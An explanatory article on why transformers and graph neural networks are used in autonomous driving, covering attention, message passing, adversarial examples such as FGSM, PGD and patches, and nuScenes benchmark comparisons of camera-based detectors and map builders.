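# Transformers and Graph Neural Networks in Autonomous Driving: Why They Are Used and How They Withstand Adversarial Attack

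## The driving pipeline, the three kinds of network and adversarial examples

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the driving. The software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into steering, braking and acceleration, and neural networks do much of this processing. Through most of the 2010s, developers usually used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a design from image recognition. Since about 2020, they have moved towards two newer families: transformers, which came from machine translation, and graph neural networks (GNNs), which suit data made of linked items, such as molecules or social networks.

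An attacker can make any of these networks produce a badly wrong output by altering its input, sometimes by too little for a person to notice. Testing whether the newer networks are more or less vulnerable to this than CNNs takes different experiments from testing whether they drive better under ordinary conditions.

### From sensors to a driving decision

A self-driving car is approaching a junction. Another car is coming from the left, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb beside a crosswalk. The classic software design handles this scene in three stages: perception, motion prediction and planning.

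Perception receives the raw sensor data. The cars that recorded the public dataset *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar, which together cover the full circle around the vehicle. The output is a list of objects, each with a category, a 3D bounding box and usually a velocity. The list might contain a car 25 metres away to the left, moving at 8 metres per second, and a pedestrian standing still 18 metres ahead. A tracker links the boxes over time to give each object a history. Many systems also build an intermediate bird's-eye-view (BEV) representation, a grid of features laid out on the ground plane around the car. Prediction and planning can use this grid directly, which *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists as one of its advantages.

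Motion prediction, also called trajectory forecasting, takes the tracks and a map showing features such as lane boundaries, crosswalks and stop signs. It outputs a future path for each road user of interest, often several candidate paths with a probability for each. At the junction, the predictor might give the other car a 70% chance of crossing at steady speed and a 30% chance of slowing for the pedestrian.

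Planning takes those predicted paths, the map, the route and the car's speed, and outputs the car's own path as a series of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. A controller converts this path into steering and braking. In this example, a sensible plan is to slow down and stop before the crosswalk.

Mistakes travel down this chain. If perception misses the pedestrian, the predictor has no track to extend and the planner has nothing to stop for. If perception is right but the predictor wrongly sends the other car across the lane, the planner may brake hard for no reason. So an attacker has more than one place to aim. (End-to-end driving models train everything jointly, from sensor input to planned path. This removes some of the boundaries between stages, though the same work still has to happen somewhere inside.)

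### Convolution, attention and message passing

The networks in these stages differ mainly in how information from one part of the input reaches another part.

In a CNN the basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of learned numbers (weights), say 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. Then it slides the filter along by one position and repeats the sum with the same weights. At position $p$ the output is

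$$y_p = \sum_{u \in \text{window}} w_u \, x_{p+u}$$

where $x$ is the input and $u$ runs over the offsets from the centre of the filter. The weights depend on the offset alone. They stay the same wherever the filter sits and whatever the image contains, so a filter that responds to a pedestrian's outline on the left of the image responds to it on the right as well, and the network needs few weights to cover a large picture.

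However, a single 3-by-3 convolutional layer connects each position only to its immediate neighbours. A second layer extends the reach to two positions, and $L$ layers extend it to $L$. The region of the input that can influence one output value, called its receptive field, is therefore $2L+1$ positions wide. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) calculates that connecting every pair among $n$ positions in a row takes on the order of $n/k$ layers with ordinary filters of width $k$, or $\log_k n$ layers with dilated filters, which leave gaps between the positions they cover. Practical CNNs also shrink the image between layers, which makes the receptive field grow faster.

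Vaswani and colleagues wanted a network in which any two positions could interact in one step, and the transformer was their answer. It works on a set of tokens, which in driving may be image patches, lane segments or the states of vehicles. Each token $i$ is a vector $h_i$. By multiplying $h_i$ with three learned matrices, the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and uses the result to mix the values:

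$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} \, v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the softmax's gradients, which training relies on, can be close to zero.

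Suppose the token for the other car at the junction has a scaled score of 2 against the pedestrian, 1 against its lane and 0 against itself. The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the output $o_i$ for that car comes from the pedestrian's value vector. If the pedestrian were not there, the weights would be different. This is the main difference from convolution, which uses the same weights for every scene.

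This is self-attention, because all the tokens belong to one set. In cross-attention, the queries come from one set and the keys and values from another. Some camera-based detectors rely on cross-attention to gather features from the images into learned vectors called object queries. They then decode each query into a detected object.

A full transformer layer runs several attention "heads" side by side (eight in the original design), each with its own matrices, so that different heads can pick up different relations. It adds the result to the token's old vector and passes the sum through a small network that handles each token separately. Attention alone doesn't account for order or position, so transformers add positional information to the tokens at the start. Because every token attends to every other, doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of attention weights, which requires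 a lot of computation with six high-resolution cameras.

A graph neural network starts from a graph: nodes, and edges that link some of them. At the junction, the nodes could be the other car, the pedestrian, the crosswalk and the nearby lane segments, with edges between things that are close together or connected by road. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, sets out one layer of message passing in three steps:

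1. For each node $i$ and each neighbour $j$, the network computes a message $m_{ij} = \psi(h_i, h_j)$.
2. It aggregates the messages that arrive at node $i$ into one vector, $m_i = \bigoplus_{j \in N(i)} m_{ij}$, where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $\bigoplus$ is a sum, a mean or a maximum.
3. It updates the node: $h_i' = \phi(h_i, m_i)$.

Here $\psi$ and $\phi$ are small learned networks. The aggregation does not depend on the order of the neighbours, which matters because the road users in a scene have no natural order. After $L$ layers, each node has received information from nodes up to $L$ edges away. This resembles the growing receptive field of a CNN, except that distance is counted in edges, and one edge can join a car to a lane 80 metres away.

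### The overlap between transformers and graph networks

Self-attention follows these three steps if every token is treated as a neighbour of every token, itself included. The message from $j$ to $i$ is $w_{ij} v_j$, the aggregation is a sum, and the rest of the transformer layer is the update. A transformer layer is therefore message passing on a fully connected graph whose edge weights the network recomputes for each input. Joshi makes this argument for the standard architecture, and *X-LogSMask* (2026) states it as a theorem.

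However, the softmax denominator depends on all the tokens, so $w_{ij} v_j$ is not strictly a function of $h_i$ and $h_j$ alone, as step 1 requires. To fix this, each message can carry the unnormalized weight and the value multiplied by that weight. The update step then divides the sum of the weighted values by the sum of the weights.

Conversely, a graph attention network, a GNN that uses attention to weight each node's neighbours, is a transformer whose attention is restricted to the edges of a given graph. A convolution also fits this template, with the positions under the filter as neighbours and weights that depend only on each neighbour's offset.

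So "transformer" and "graph network" are overlapping labels, and some driving models deserve both. *VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes its motion predictor as a hierarchical graph neural network, and the predictor's top layer is self-attention over a fully connected graph. The remaining distinction is partly a design choice about whether to fix in advance which elements may exchange information or leave that to learned weights, and partly a matter of hardware. Graphics processors are very good at the large dense matrix multiplications used in full attention, whereas message passing on a sparse graph involves a lot of looking up and scattering of data. According to Joshi, transformers therefore train orders of magnitude faster at typical problem sizes. If a transformer beats a GNN on some benchmark, it could be because it was faster to train at scale, so the result is weak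 evidence about graphs as such.

### Adversarial examples

Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to make a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small, where $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct answer and the loss a measure of error. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a constrained maximization:

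$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The altered input $x + \delta$ is the adversarial example. The constraint limits the change in each input value to at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. If colour values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8, which is hard to see. The budget matters a great deal when comparing results, because almost any model fails if the budget is large enough.

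The attacker's choice of loss depends on the stage under attack. For 3D detectors, Xie and colleagues use one loss to make the detector misclassify objects and another to corrupt its estimates of their position, heading and velocity. For a motion predictor, the obvious loss is the distance between the predicted path and the true one. An attack is called targeted if it aims to cause a particular error and untargeted if any error will do.

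Nobody can solve the maximization exactly for a large network, so attacks approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input value, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction.

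Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes can have large effects because they add up across many inputs. If a linear function has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with $n$, even though no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. For camera images $n$ is large, since one nuScenes image, at 1600 by 900 pixels, contains more than four million colour values. The common types of neural network are nearly linear over short distances, and in 2014 a convolutional network had an error rate of 87% on a standard set of small photographs altered with FGSM.

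Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, it usually finds more damaging inputs than FGSM does. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed. Withstanding FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from small images and did not prove the conjecture, but it made PGD the usual test of robustness.

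Both methods change every pixel a little, whereas an adversarial patch changes only a small area but can change it by any amount. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimized a patch to make a classifier output a chosen class, on average, across many images and random positions, sizes and rotations. Because of this averaging, the patch doesn't depend on one particular background. In their demonstration, a CNN labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

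Patches matter for driving because someone could print one and put it on an object by the road. To change every pixel, an attacker would have to alter the camera images inside the car in real time, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice. Pixel attacks are still useful for measuring how badly a network can fail within a given perturbation budget, but less useful for judging how likely such an attack is.

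Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model, or must craft the input on another model and hope that it also works on the target, an effect called transfer. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current US government taxonomy, uses the same division and gives transferability its own heading.

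Transfer is common but uneven. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network for handwritten digits with one that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made on itself, but only 40.9% of those made on the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the ordinary one. So a low success rate for transferred attacks does not show that a model is robust, because the two models may have different weak spots.

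### Weather and noise are a different test

Rain, darkness, motion blur and a broken camera also degrade a network's output, and resistance to them is called natural robustness. Unlike adversarial perturbations, these disturbances are not designed to increase the loss, so a model can handle them well and still fail under attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training digit classifiers on images with random noise as large as the attack budget. Against FGSM, these networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on noise helped little because random changes mostly cancel out when the network adds them up, while adversarial changes all push in one direction.

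*Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the same detectors separately under natural disturbances and adversarial attacks. BEVFormer, a camera-based transformer model, scored 37.2 by day and 20.1 at night on mAP, the main accuracy measure for detection. The ranking of designs under natural disturbances did not carry over to attacks. Camera-based models with an explicit bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid tended to be steadier than their counterparts under corruptions such as blur, but more vulnerable to adversarial noise.

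### Datasets and scores

nuScenes, the dataset from Caesar and colleagues, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with 3D boxes drawn by human annotators twice per second. It dates from 2019, but *OmniScene* (2025) still treats it as a standard benchmark for perception, prediction and planning.

The main detection score in nuScenes is mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance, measured on the ground plane, of the centre of a real object of the same class. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Accepting less confident detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, though nuScenes leaves out the part where either value is below 10%. mAP is the mean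 over ten object classes and distance thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors, for position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing):

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \left(1 - \min(1, e_k)\right)\right]$$

Two early detectors with almost the same mAP show why NDS includes the extra terms. PointPillars, which uses lidar, had an mAP of 30.5%, and MonoDIS, which uses single camera images, had 30.4%. The errors of PointPillars were 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37, so its five terms add up to 3.00 and its NDS is (1.525 + 3.00)/10, or 45.3%. MonoDIS had a velocity error of 1.55 metres per second, which the formula caps at 1, so its velocity term is zero. Its NDS is 38.4%.

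The five errors are measured only on objects the model detected. An attack that makes the model miss half the pedestrians lowers mAP but may leave the error terms almost unchanged, so NDS can fall by a smaller proportion than mAP. Neither score depends on where a miss happens, so missing a pedestrian on the crosswalk lowers it as much as missing one on a distant pavement.

Motion prediction has its own datasets. The version of Argoverse that Gao and colleagues used has 333,000 five-second sequences, and the model receives the first two seconds and has to predict the remaining three. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from Alphabet's robotaxi company, the model receives about one second of history and has to predict the next eight.

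The usual scores are average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between predicted and true positions over the whole path, and final displacement error (FDE), the distance at the last step. Suppose that the other car at the junction brakes for the pedestrian, and that the model did not predict this:

| Time | True distance travelled | Predicted distance travelled | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
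| 1 s | 5.0 m | 5.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 8.0 m | 9.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 3 s | 9.0 m | 13.0 m | 4.0 m |

The ADE is (0.5 + 1.5 + 4.0)/3 = 2.0 metres, and the FDE is 4.0 metres. Errors normally grow with time, so an FDE at three seconds is not comparable to one at eight seconds. Many benchmarks also let a model submit several candidate paths and use only the closest one to calculate the scores, which are then called minADE and minFDE. This is more lenient than real traffic, where the planner has to act before anyone knows which candidate was right.

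## Benchmark evidence for transformers in scene understanding

A planner works with positions in metres around the car, and a camera doesn't measure any. Each pixel only records the light that arrived from one direction. If $p = (x, y, 1)$ is a pixel and the matrix $K$ holds the camera's focal length and image centre, the pixel shows the point

$$P = K^{-1}(d \, p)$$

where $d$ is the depth, the distance from the camera measured along its viewing axis. Nothing in the pixel itself gives $d$, so the formula describes a whole line of possible points. An adult 1.8 metres tall who stands 18 metres away takes up as much height in the image as a 90-centimetre toddler 9 metres away.

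The car also has to merge six such pictures into one. The simplest method, used by the 2021 convolutional detector FCOS3D, runs a detector on each image separately, moves the resulting boxes into a shared coordinate frame and deletes duplicates where two cameras overlap. Philion and Fidler (2020) had already objected in *Lift, Splat, Shoot* that the merging step in this general approach is a fixed rule, so the network can't learn from data how to combine its cameras, and errors in the planner's output can't be used to improve perception.

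Transformers could combine images from multiple cameras inside the network. They had a serious convolutional competitor, though, and the published scores are weaker evidence for the benefits of attention than they first appear.

### Predicting a depth for every pixel

Philion and Fidler kept convolution and made the network guess the depth. A CNN processes each image and outputs two things for each position in its feature map: a context vector $c$, which describes what is there, and a probability $\alpha_d$ for each depth $d$, in one-metre steps from 4 to 45 metres. The "lift" step places a copy of the context vector at every depth along the ray, scaled by the probability:

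$$c_d = \alpha_d \, c$$

If the network gives 18 metres a probability of 0.6 and 19 metres 0.4, the point at 18 metres receives $0.6c$, the point at 19 metres receives $0.4c$, and the rest of the ray receives nothing. The "splat" step divides the ground into a grid of half-metre cells and adds up the vectors from all the cameras within each cell. A second CNN processes this BEV grid. Training requires no depth sensor, because the network learns the depth probabilities from errors in the final output.

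Philion and Fidler tested how well Lift-Splat marks the cells that cars occupy on nuScenes. They scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by prediction and truth as a percentage of the total area they cover. Lift-Splat scored 32.1, while a CNN of about the same size without the built-in camera geometry scored 22.8. Both networks are convolutional, so the 9-point gap measures the benefit of the geometry. A model given depth from a single lidar scan scored 40.3, so estimating depth from camera images still lowered accuracy considerably.

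Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *BEVDet*, turned this design into an object detector. (They call the lift-and-splat module a "view transformer", but it contains no attention.) Their first version overfitted, with mAP peaking at 23.0 after four passes through the training data and falling to 17.4 after twenty. Part of the reason is that each moment in nuScenes supplies six images but only one BEV grid, so the later part of the network has fewer examples to learn from. Huang and colleagues then randomly flipped, rotated and rescaled the BEV features together with the true boxes, and varied the camera images as well. These changes raised the final mAP by 13.8 points, to 31.2, without any change to the network. When two papers use different training recipes, the difference in their scores may therefore come partly from the recipes.

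*BEVDepth* (2022) traced a remaining weakness to unreliable depth estimates and trained the depth prediction directly. Xie and colleagues explain that the target depths come from lidar points projected onto the images, so the detector needs lidar only during training. They list BEVDepth with an mAP of 33.3 and BEVDet with 29.9, both using the same image size and the same ResNet-50 backbone, the CNN that extracts image features.

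### Object queries

The attention-based approach starts from objects instead of pixels. It goes back to DETR, a transformer for object detection in 2D images that Carion and colleagues published in 2020. DETR uses a fixed set of object queries and, after cross-attention to the image, turns each query into either one box or a "no object" label.

Training has to settle which query should have found which object. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DETR3D*, set out for their own 3D version, an algorithm searches for the assignment $\sigma$ with the lowest total cost:

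$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_j \left[ -\hat{p}_{\sigma(j)}(c_j) + \left\| b_j - \hat{b}_{\sigma(j)} \right\|_1 \right]$$

The sum runs over the real objects $j$, with class $c_j$ and box $b_j$. The matched query assigns probability $\hat{p}$ to the correct class and predicts the box $\hat{b}$. Suppose two queries both put a box on the car approaching the junction. The assignment matches the car to the better one, and the training loss pushes the other towards "no object", so the queries learn not to duplicate each other. Earlier detectors needed non-maximum suppression, which deletes overlapping boxes after prediction, to remove duplicates.

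DETR3D extends the idea to several cameras. Each of its six layers does the following:

1. A small network turns each query into a 3D reference point, which is a guess at the centre of an object.
2. The known camera matrices project that point into all six images.
3. The model reads the image features where the point lands, averages them over the cameras that have the point in view and adds the average to the query.
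4. The queries exchange information through self-attention.

A pedestrian who is visible in both the front and the front-left camera contributes features from both to a single query, so the merging happens inside the network. The projection runs from 3D to the image, which doesn't require a depth estimate. In the paper's equations, step 3 is a plain average, without attention weights, so the only attention proper is among the queries. (Wang and colleagues also point to a graph network, Object DGCNN, which detects objects in lidar data by message passing and needs no clean-up step either.)

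Depth estimation remains a core challenge, however, as Wang and colleagues concede. A reference point that is too far away but on the right line of sight projects onto the same pixel as the correct point, so the model samples the same features from that camera. DETR3D placed objects less accurately than FCOS3D, with an average position error of 0.86 metres against 0.79.

*PETR* (2022) does not use the projection and sampling steps. It computes a 3D position embedding for each image location, a vector that encodes the points in space that location could show, and adds it to the image feature. In the pseudo-code for PETR in *FQ-PETR* (2025), cross-attention uses these sums as keys and the plain image features as values. Comparing a query's vector with the keys can thus identify the relevant pixels, and the query can draw on every location in every camera's image.

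Full cross-attention takes a lot of computation when there are many queries. At one sixteenth of full resolution, six nuScenes images have about 33,600 locations in total. With 900 queries, the number at which DETR3D's accuracy levelled off, full cross-attention computes about 30 million weights per head. With one query for each cell of a 200 by 200 grid, it would compute about 1.3 billion.

### A grid of queries with a memory

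*BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) represents the scene as a bird's-eye-view grid, with one query for each of its 40,000 cells. Each cell is about half a metre wide. The model limits computation by restricting the locations each query attends to.

In spatial cross-attention, the model takes four points above each other in the cell, at heights from 5 metres below to 3 metres above the origin, and projects them into the cameras. Around each projected point $p$, each attention head samples the image features $x$ at four nearby positions. Leaving out the learned matrices, its output is

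$$o = \sum_{k=1}^{4} a_k \, x(p + \Delta p_k)$$

In deformable attention, which Li and colleagues adapted from a faster successor of DETR, the network predicts the offsets $\Delta p_k$ and the weights $a_k$, with the weights summing to one. At a given resolution, each head samples 16 positions per camera, whereas full attention would cover 5,600.

Temporal self-attention adds information from the previous moment. The model keeps the previous BEV grid and shifts it to compensate for the vehicle's own motion, so that each cell covers the same patch of road in both grids. Each query then attends to both the current grid and the old one. A parked car stays in the same cell, but a car moving at 8 metres per second moves about eight cells in half a second, and the learned offsets let the query attend to cells that far away.

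On the nuScenes test set, BEVFormer scored 56.9 on NDS and 48.1 on mAP, while DETR3D, with the same backbone, scored 47.9 and 41.2. Li and colleagues also trained a version of BEVFormer without past frames, which scored 49.5 on NDS. Past frames therefore account for 7.4 of the 9.0 NDS points between BEVFormer and DETR3D, and other differences account for 1.6. Better speed estimates contributed 4.6 of those 7.4 points, because the velocity error fell from 0.84 to 0.38 metres per second and NDS gives each error term a weight of one tenth. A single image contains very little information about speed, so single-frame detectors are at a disadvantage on NDS whatever their architecture.

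Memory of past frames also helps in driving. For objects that were at most 40% visible, BEVFormer's recall was more than 6 points higher than that of DETR3D or of its own single-frame version. Models can also use past frames without attention, as the multi-frame version of BEVDepth does.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing attention itself. They kept the detection head and other settings and swapped only the part that fills the BEV grid, without using past frames:

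| How the BEV grid gets its features | NDS | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Splat (predicted depth) | 39.7 | 34.8 |
| Full attention to all image locations | 40.4 | 32.5 |
| Projected points only, no learned offsets or weights | 42.3 | 35.1 |
| Deformable attention around the projected points | 44.8 | 37.5 |

Full attention had the lowest mAP of the four methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because full attention used so much memory that Li and colleagues had to give it a coarser grid and only one scale of image features, but that memory use is also a practical argument against it. Reading features at fixed projected points involves hardly any attention, yet it beat Lift-Splat on NDS and roughly matched it on mAP. Learned offsets and weights added another 2.5 points of NDS and 2.4 of mAP. This gain is probably the best available estimate of what attention contributed here, and it is much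 smaller than the headline figure of 9 points.

Even the remaining gap to Lift-Splat may partly reflect a weak baseline. Because the comparison kept "other settings" the same, the Lift-Splat version presumably had neither BEVDet's augmentation of the BEV grid nor BEVDepth's lidar supervision, each of which improved results by several points elsewhere.

### What else changes between detectors

Most comparisons between papers are much less controlled than this. The table below lists results on the nuScenes validation set. The figures for PETR and BEVDepth are from Xie and colleagues, and the others are from Wang, Huang and Li and their colleagues. ResNet and VoVNet are CNNs, and Swin is a transformer.

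| Detector | Step from images to 3D | Image backbone | Image width (pixels) | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Each image separately | ResNet-101 | 1600 | 29.9 | 37.3 |
| DETR3D | Object queries | ResNet-101 | 1600 | 30.3 | 37.4 |
| DETR3D, backbone from FCOS3D | Object queries | ResNet-101 | 1600 | 34.6 | 42.5 |
| PETR | Object queries | ResNet-50 | 1408 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| PETR | Object queries | VoVNet | 1600 | 40.4 | 45.5 |
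| BEVDet | Predicted depth | ResNet-50 | 704 | 29.8 | 37.9 |
| BEVDepth | Predicted depth | ResNet-50 | 704 | 33.3 | 40.6 |
| BEVDet | Predicted depth | Swin-Base | 1600 | 39.3 | 47.2 |
| BEVFormer, single frame | Grid of queries | ResNet-101 | 1600 | 37.5 | 44.8 |
| BEVFormer | Grid of queries | ResNet-101 | 1600 | 41.6 | 51.7 |

The labels "transformer" and "CNN" don't fit these rows well. DETR3D and BEVFormer are classed as transformers but extract image features with a convolutional backbone, while the best version of BEVDet, classed as a CNN, has a transformer backbone. That version scores higher than the single-frame BEVFormer but has nearly twice as many parameters, and one could cite the same two rows as evidence for either architecture.

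DETR3D's performance depended heavily on the weights from which its training started. With ordinary training, it matched FCOS3D, the convolutional detector that processes each image separately. When Wang and colleagues initialized DETR3D's backbone with weights from a trained FCOS3D, its NDS rose by 5.1 points, giving it the overall lead. FCOS3D gained only 2.0 points from a second round of training that started from the same kind of weights.

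The result for regions where two cameras overlap is more convincing. DETR3D led there by 35.6 to 31.7 on NDS without using weights from another model. Objects in these regions often extend past the edge of an image, so combining camera views inside the network should help. However, these regions contain only 9.7% of the boxes in the validation set.

Wang and colleagues also compared DETR3D with a detector that predicts a depth map, converts it into an artificial lidar scan and detects objects in that scan. This detector reached an mAP of only 4.8, and they suggested that errors in the depth map compound. But they had to build the detector themselves, and two months later BEVDet, which also predicts depth, matched DETR3D. The result is evidence against that one pipeline, but only weak evidence against depth prediction in general.

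For PETR, the larger backbone and wider images together added almost 9 points of NDS. BEVDet's tests measured some of these effects separately. Doubling the image width from 704 to 1408 pixels, with the same BEV grid, raised mAP from 31.5 to 36.0. Replacing a ResNet-50 backbone with a Swin transformer of about the same size, a direct comparison of convolution and attention at the image stage, raised mAP from 29.8 to 31.2. With somewhat larger images, Swin scored 33.3 and ResNet-101 scored 33.0.

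Zhu and colleagues chose five camera-based detectors of similar size, with 48 to 60 million parameters. The two with transformer blocks, DETR3D and BEVFormer, had mAPs of 34.7 and 37.0, while the three convolutional detectors ranged from 29.2 to 33.2. The similar sizes make this comparison fairer than one based on headline results, but two of the convolutional detectors received smaller images.

### The case for convolution

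Speed is the strongest argument for BEVDet over DETR3D. Huang and colleagues measured 16.7 frames per second for BEVDet with a ResNet-50 and 2.0 for DETR3D, at nearly equal accuracy. At 2 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 7 metres between frames. Much of BEVDet's lead came from using images with an eighth as many pixels as DETR3D's. The large version of BEVDet, on bigger images, ran at only 1.9 frames per second, but it performed almost three times as many arithmetic operations per frame as DETR3D, which suggests that its regular structure suits graphics processors better. Huang and colleagues attribute DETR3D's slowness to its complex calculation pipeline.

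Defenders of attention can point out that convolution was the bottleneck in BEVFormer at the image size tested. On a V100 graphics processor, the convolutional backbone took 391 milliseconds per frame, the attention-based encoder 130 and the detection head 19, so speeding up attention could save only a limited share of the total. Li and colleagues cut the encoder's time to 7 milliseconds by using one layer, a coarser grid and a single scale of image features. NDS fell from 51.7 to 47.8, still well above DETR3D's score.

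Convolution is reputed to learn from less data because it applies the same filter at every position in the image. The detector results partly support this. Li and colleagues name long training time as DETR's main drawback, and DETR3D needed the borrowed weights to pull ahead. But BEVDet, which has a convolutional BEV encoder, overfitted badly on the roughly 28,000 annotated training samples in nuScenes until Huang and colleagues changed the augmentation, so neither approach looks especially data-efficient.

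Depth-based detectors caught up by improving their depth estimates and using information from earlier frames. *BEVDepth* appeared three months after *BEVFormer* and reported a new state of the art on the nuScenes leaderboard, using supervised depth, several frames and a faster way of pooling features into the grid.

These scores are from 2021 and 2022, so they are better evidence of why transformers were adopted than of current accuracy. Convolution is still used at the image stage. Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) write in *D2HDMap* that a typical camera-based map builder starts with an image backbone such as ResNet, a convolutional network, or DINOv2, a large vision transformer. They use ResNet.

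### Queries for maps and for planning

Transformers were appealing not only for their accuracy in object detection but also because a single bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid can serve several tasks at once and queries can produce outputs other than bounding boxes.

Li and colleagues trained BEVFormer to detect objects and to mark roads and lanes on the same grid. Joint training left detection about as good (52.0 against 51.7 NDS) but lowered the lane score from 25.7 to 23.9. Their Lift-Splat version could also do both tasks, but less accurately. The BEV grid therefore lets tasks share work regardless of how the network fills it.

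Map building uses queries in a more specific way. Many driving systems rely on a detailed stored map, which is expensive to maintain and misleading after roadworks. Online map builders instead draw the map from camera images as the car drives. According to Shon and colleagues, an early system called HDMapNet labelled grid cells and needed further processing to turn them into lines, and VectorMapNet later learned to output the lines directly. MapTR, a transformer, also outputs each lane divider, road edge or crosswalk as a series of points. A divider's points can be listed from either end and a crosswalk's from any corner, so MapTR's training accepts every equivalent order as correct.

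Published map scores need care, because the original training and test portions of nuScenes overlap geographically. A model can do well by remembering a street. Shon and colleagues report results on a division of the data that keeps the places apart:

| Map builder | Crosswalk AP | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 15.8 | 18.0 |
| MapTR | 7.5 | 22.1 |
| MapTRv2 | 16.2 | 29.9 |
| StreamMapNet | 31.2 | 33.8 |
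| MapDiffusion | 32.9 | 35.6 |
| D2HDMap | 22.4 | 44.8 |

The mean covers crosswalks, lane dividers and road boundaries, with a tolerance of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. D2HDMap has the highest mean, but it receives lane centre lines as an input. Without them at test time, it scored 37.8. MapTR rarely got crosswalks right on unfamiliar streets, while StreamMapNet, which carries queries over from frame to frame, did much better. This difference matters at a junction like the one in the earlier example. The table includes no convolutional model trained the same way, so it can't show whether attention was necessary for these results, but it does show how much later designs have improved on MapTR.

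UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end driving models from 2023, extend the use of queries to planning. In UniAD, some queries track individual road users over time and others represent parts of the map. The prediction stage attends to both to forecast the road users' paths, and a query for the car itself then gathers the information the planner needs. VAD works similarly but describes the scene more compactly, representing lanes and predicted paths as lists of points. Training can then use errors in the planned path to improve perception, as Philion and Fidler had hoped in 2020.

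UniAD and VAD became known for good results on recorded drives, where the score compares the planned path with the human driver's. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both models in a simulator that rebuilds nuScenes scenes and renders new camera images as the simulated car moves. UniAD completed 39% of its routes on average and VAD 50%. Small deviations from the recorded path led to unfamiliar camera views, which caused larger errors.

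Lin and colleagues then kept the original networks frozen and added two components, one that proposes corrections to the planned path and one that estimates which proposal will turn out best. Route completion rose to 94% for UniAD and 95% for VAD. These figures are probably inflated, because the added components were trained in the same simulator used to test them. Still, the query-based networks hadn't changed, so much of the failure seems to have come from training on recorded drives alone.

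## Benchmark evidence for graph networks and transformers in motion prediction

UniAD and VAD forecast other road users' paths in the same network that processes camera images. Most motion prediction research instead starts from finished tracks and a stored map, which contain far less data than six camera images. In Waymo's in-house driving data, Gao and colleagues described an average scene with only about 800 short line segments, 205 for the map and 590 for the tracks.

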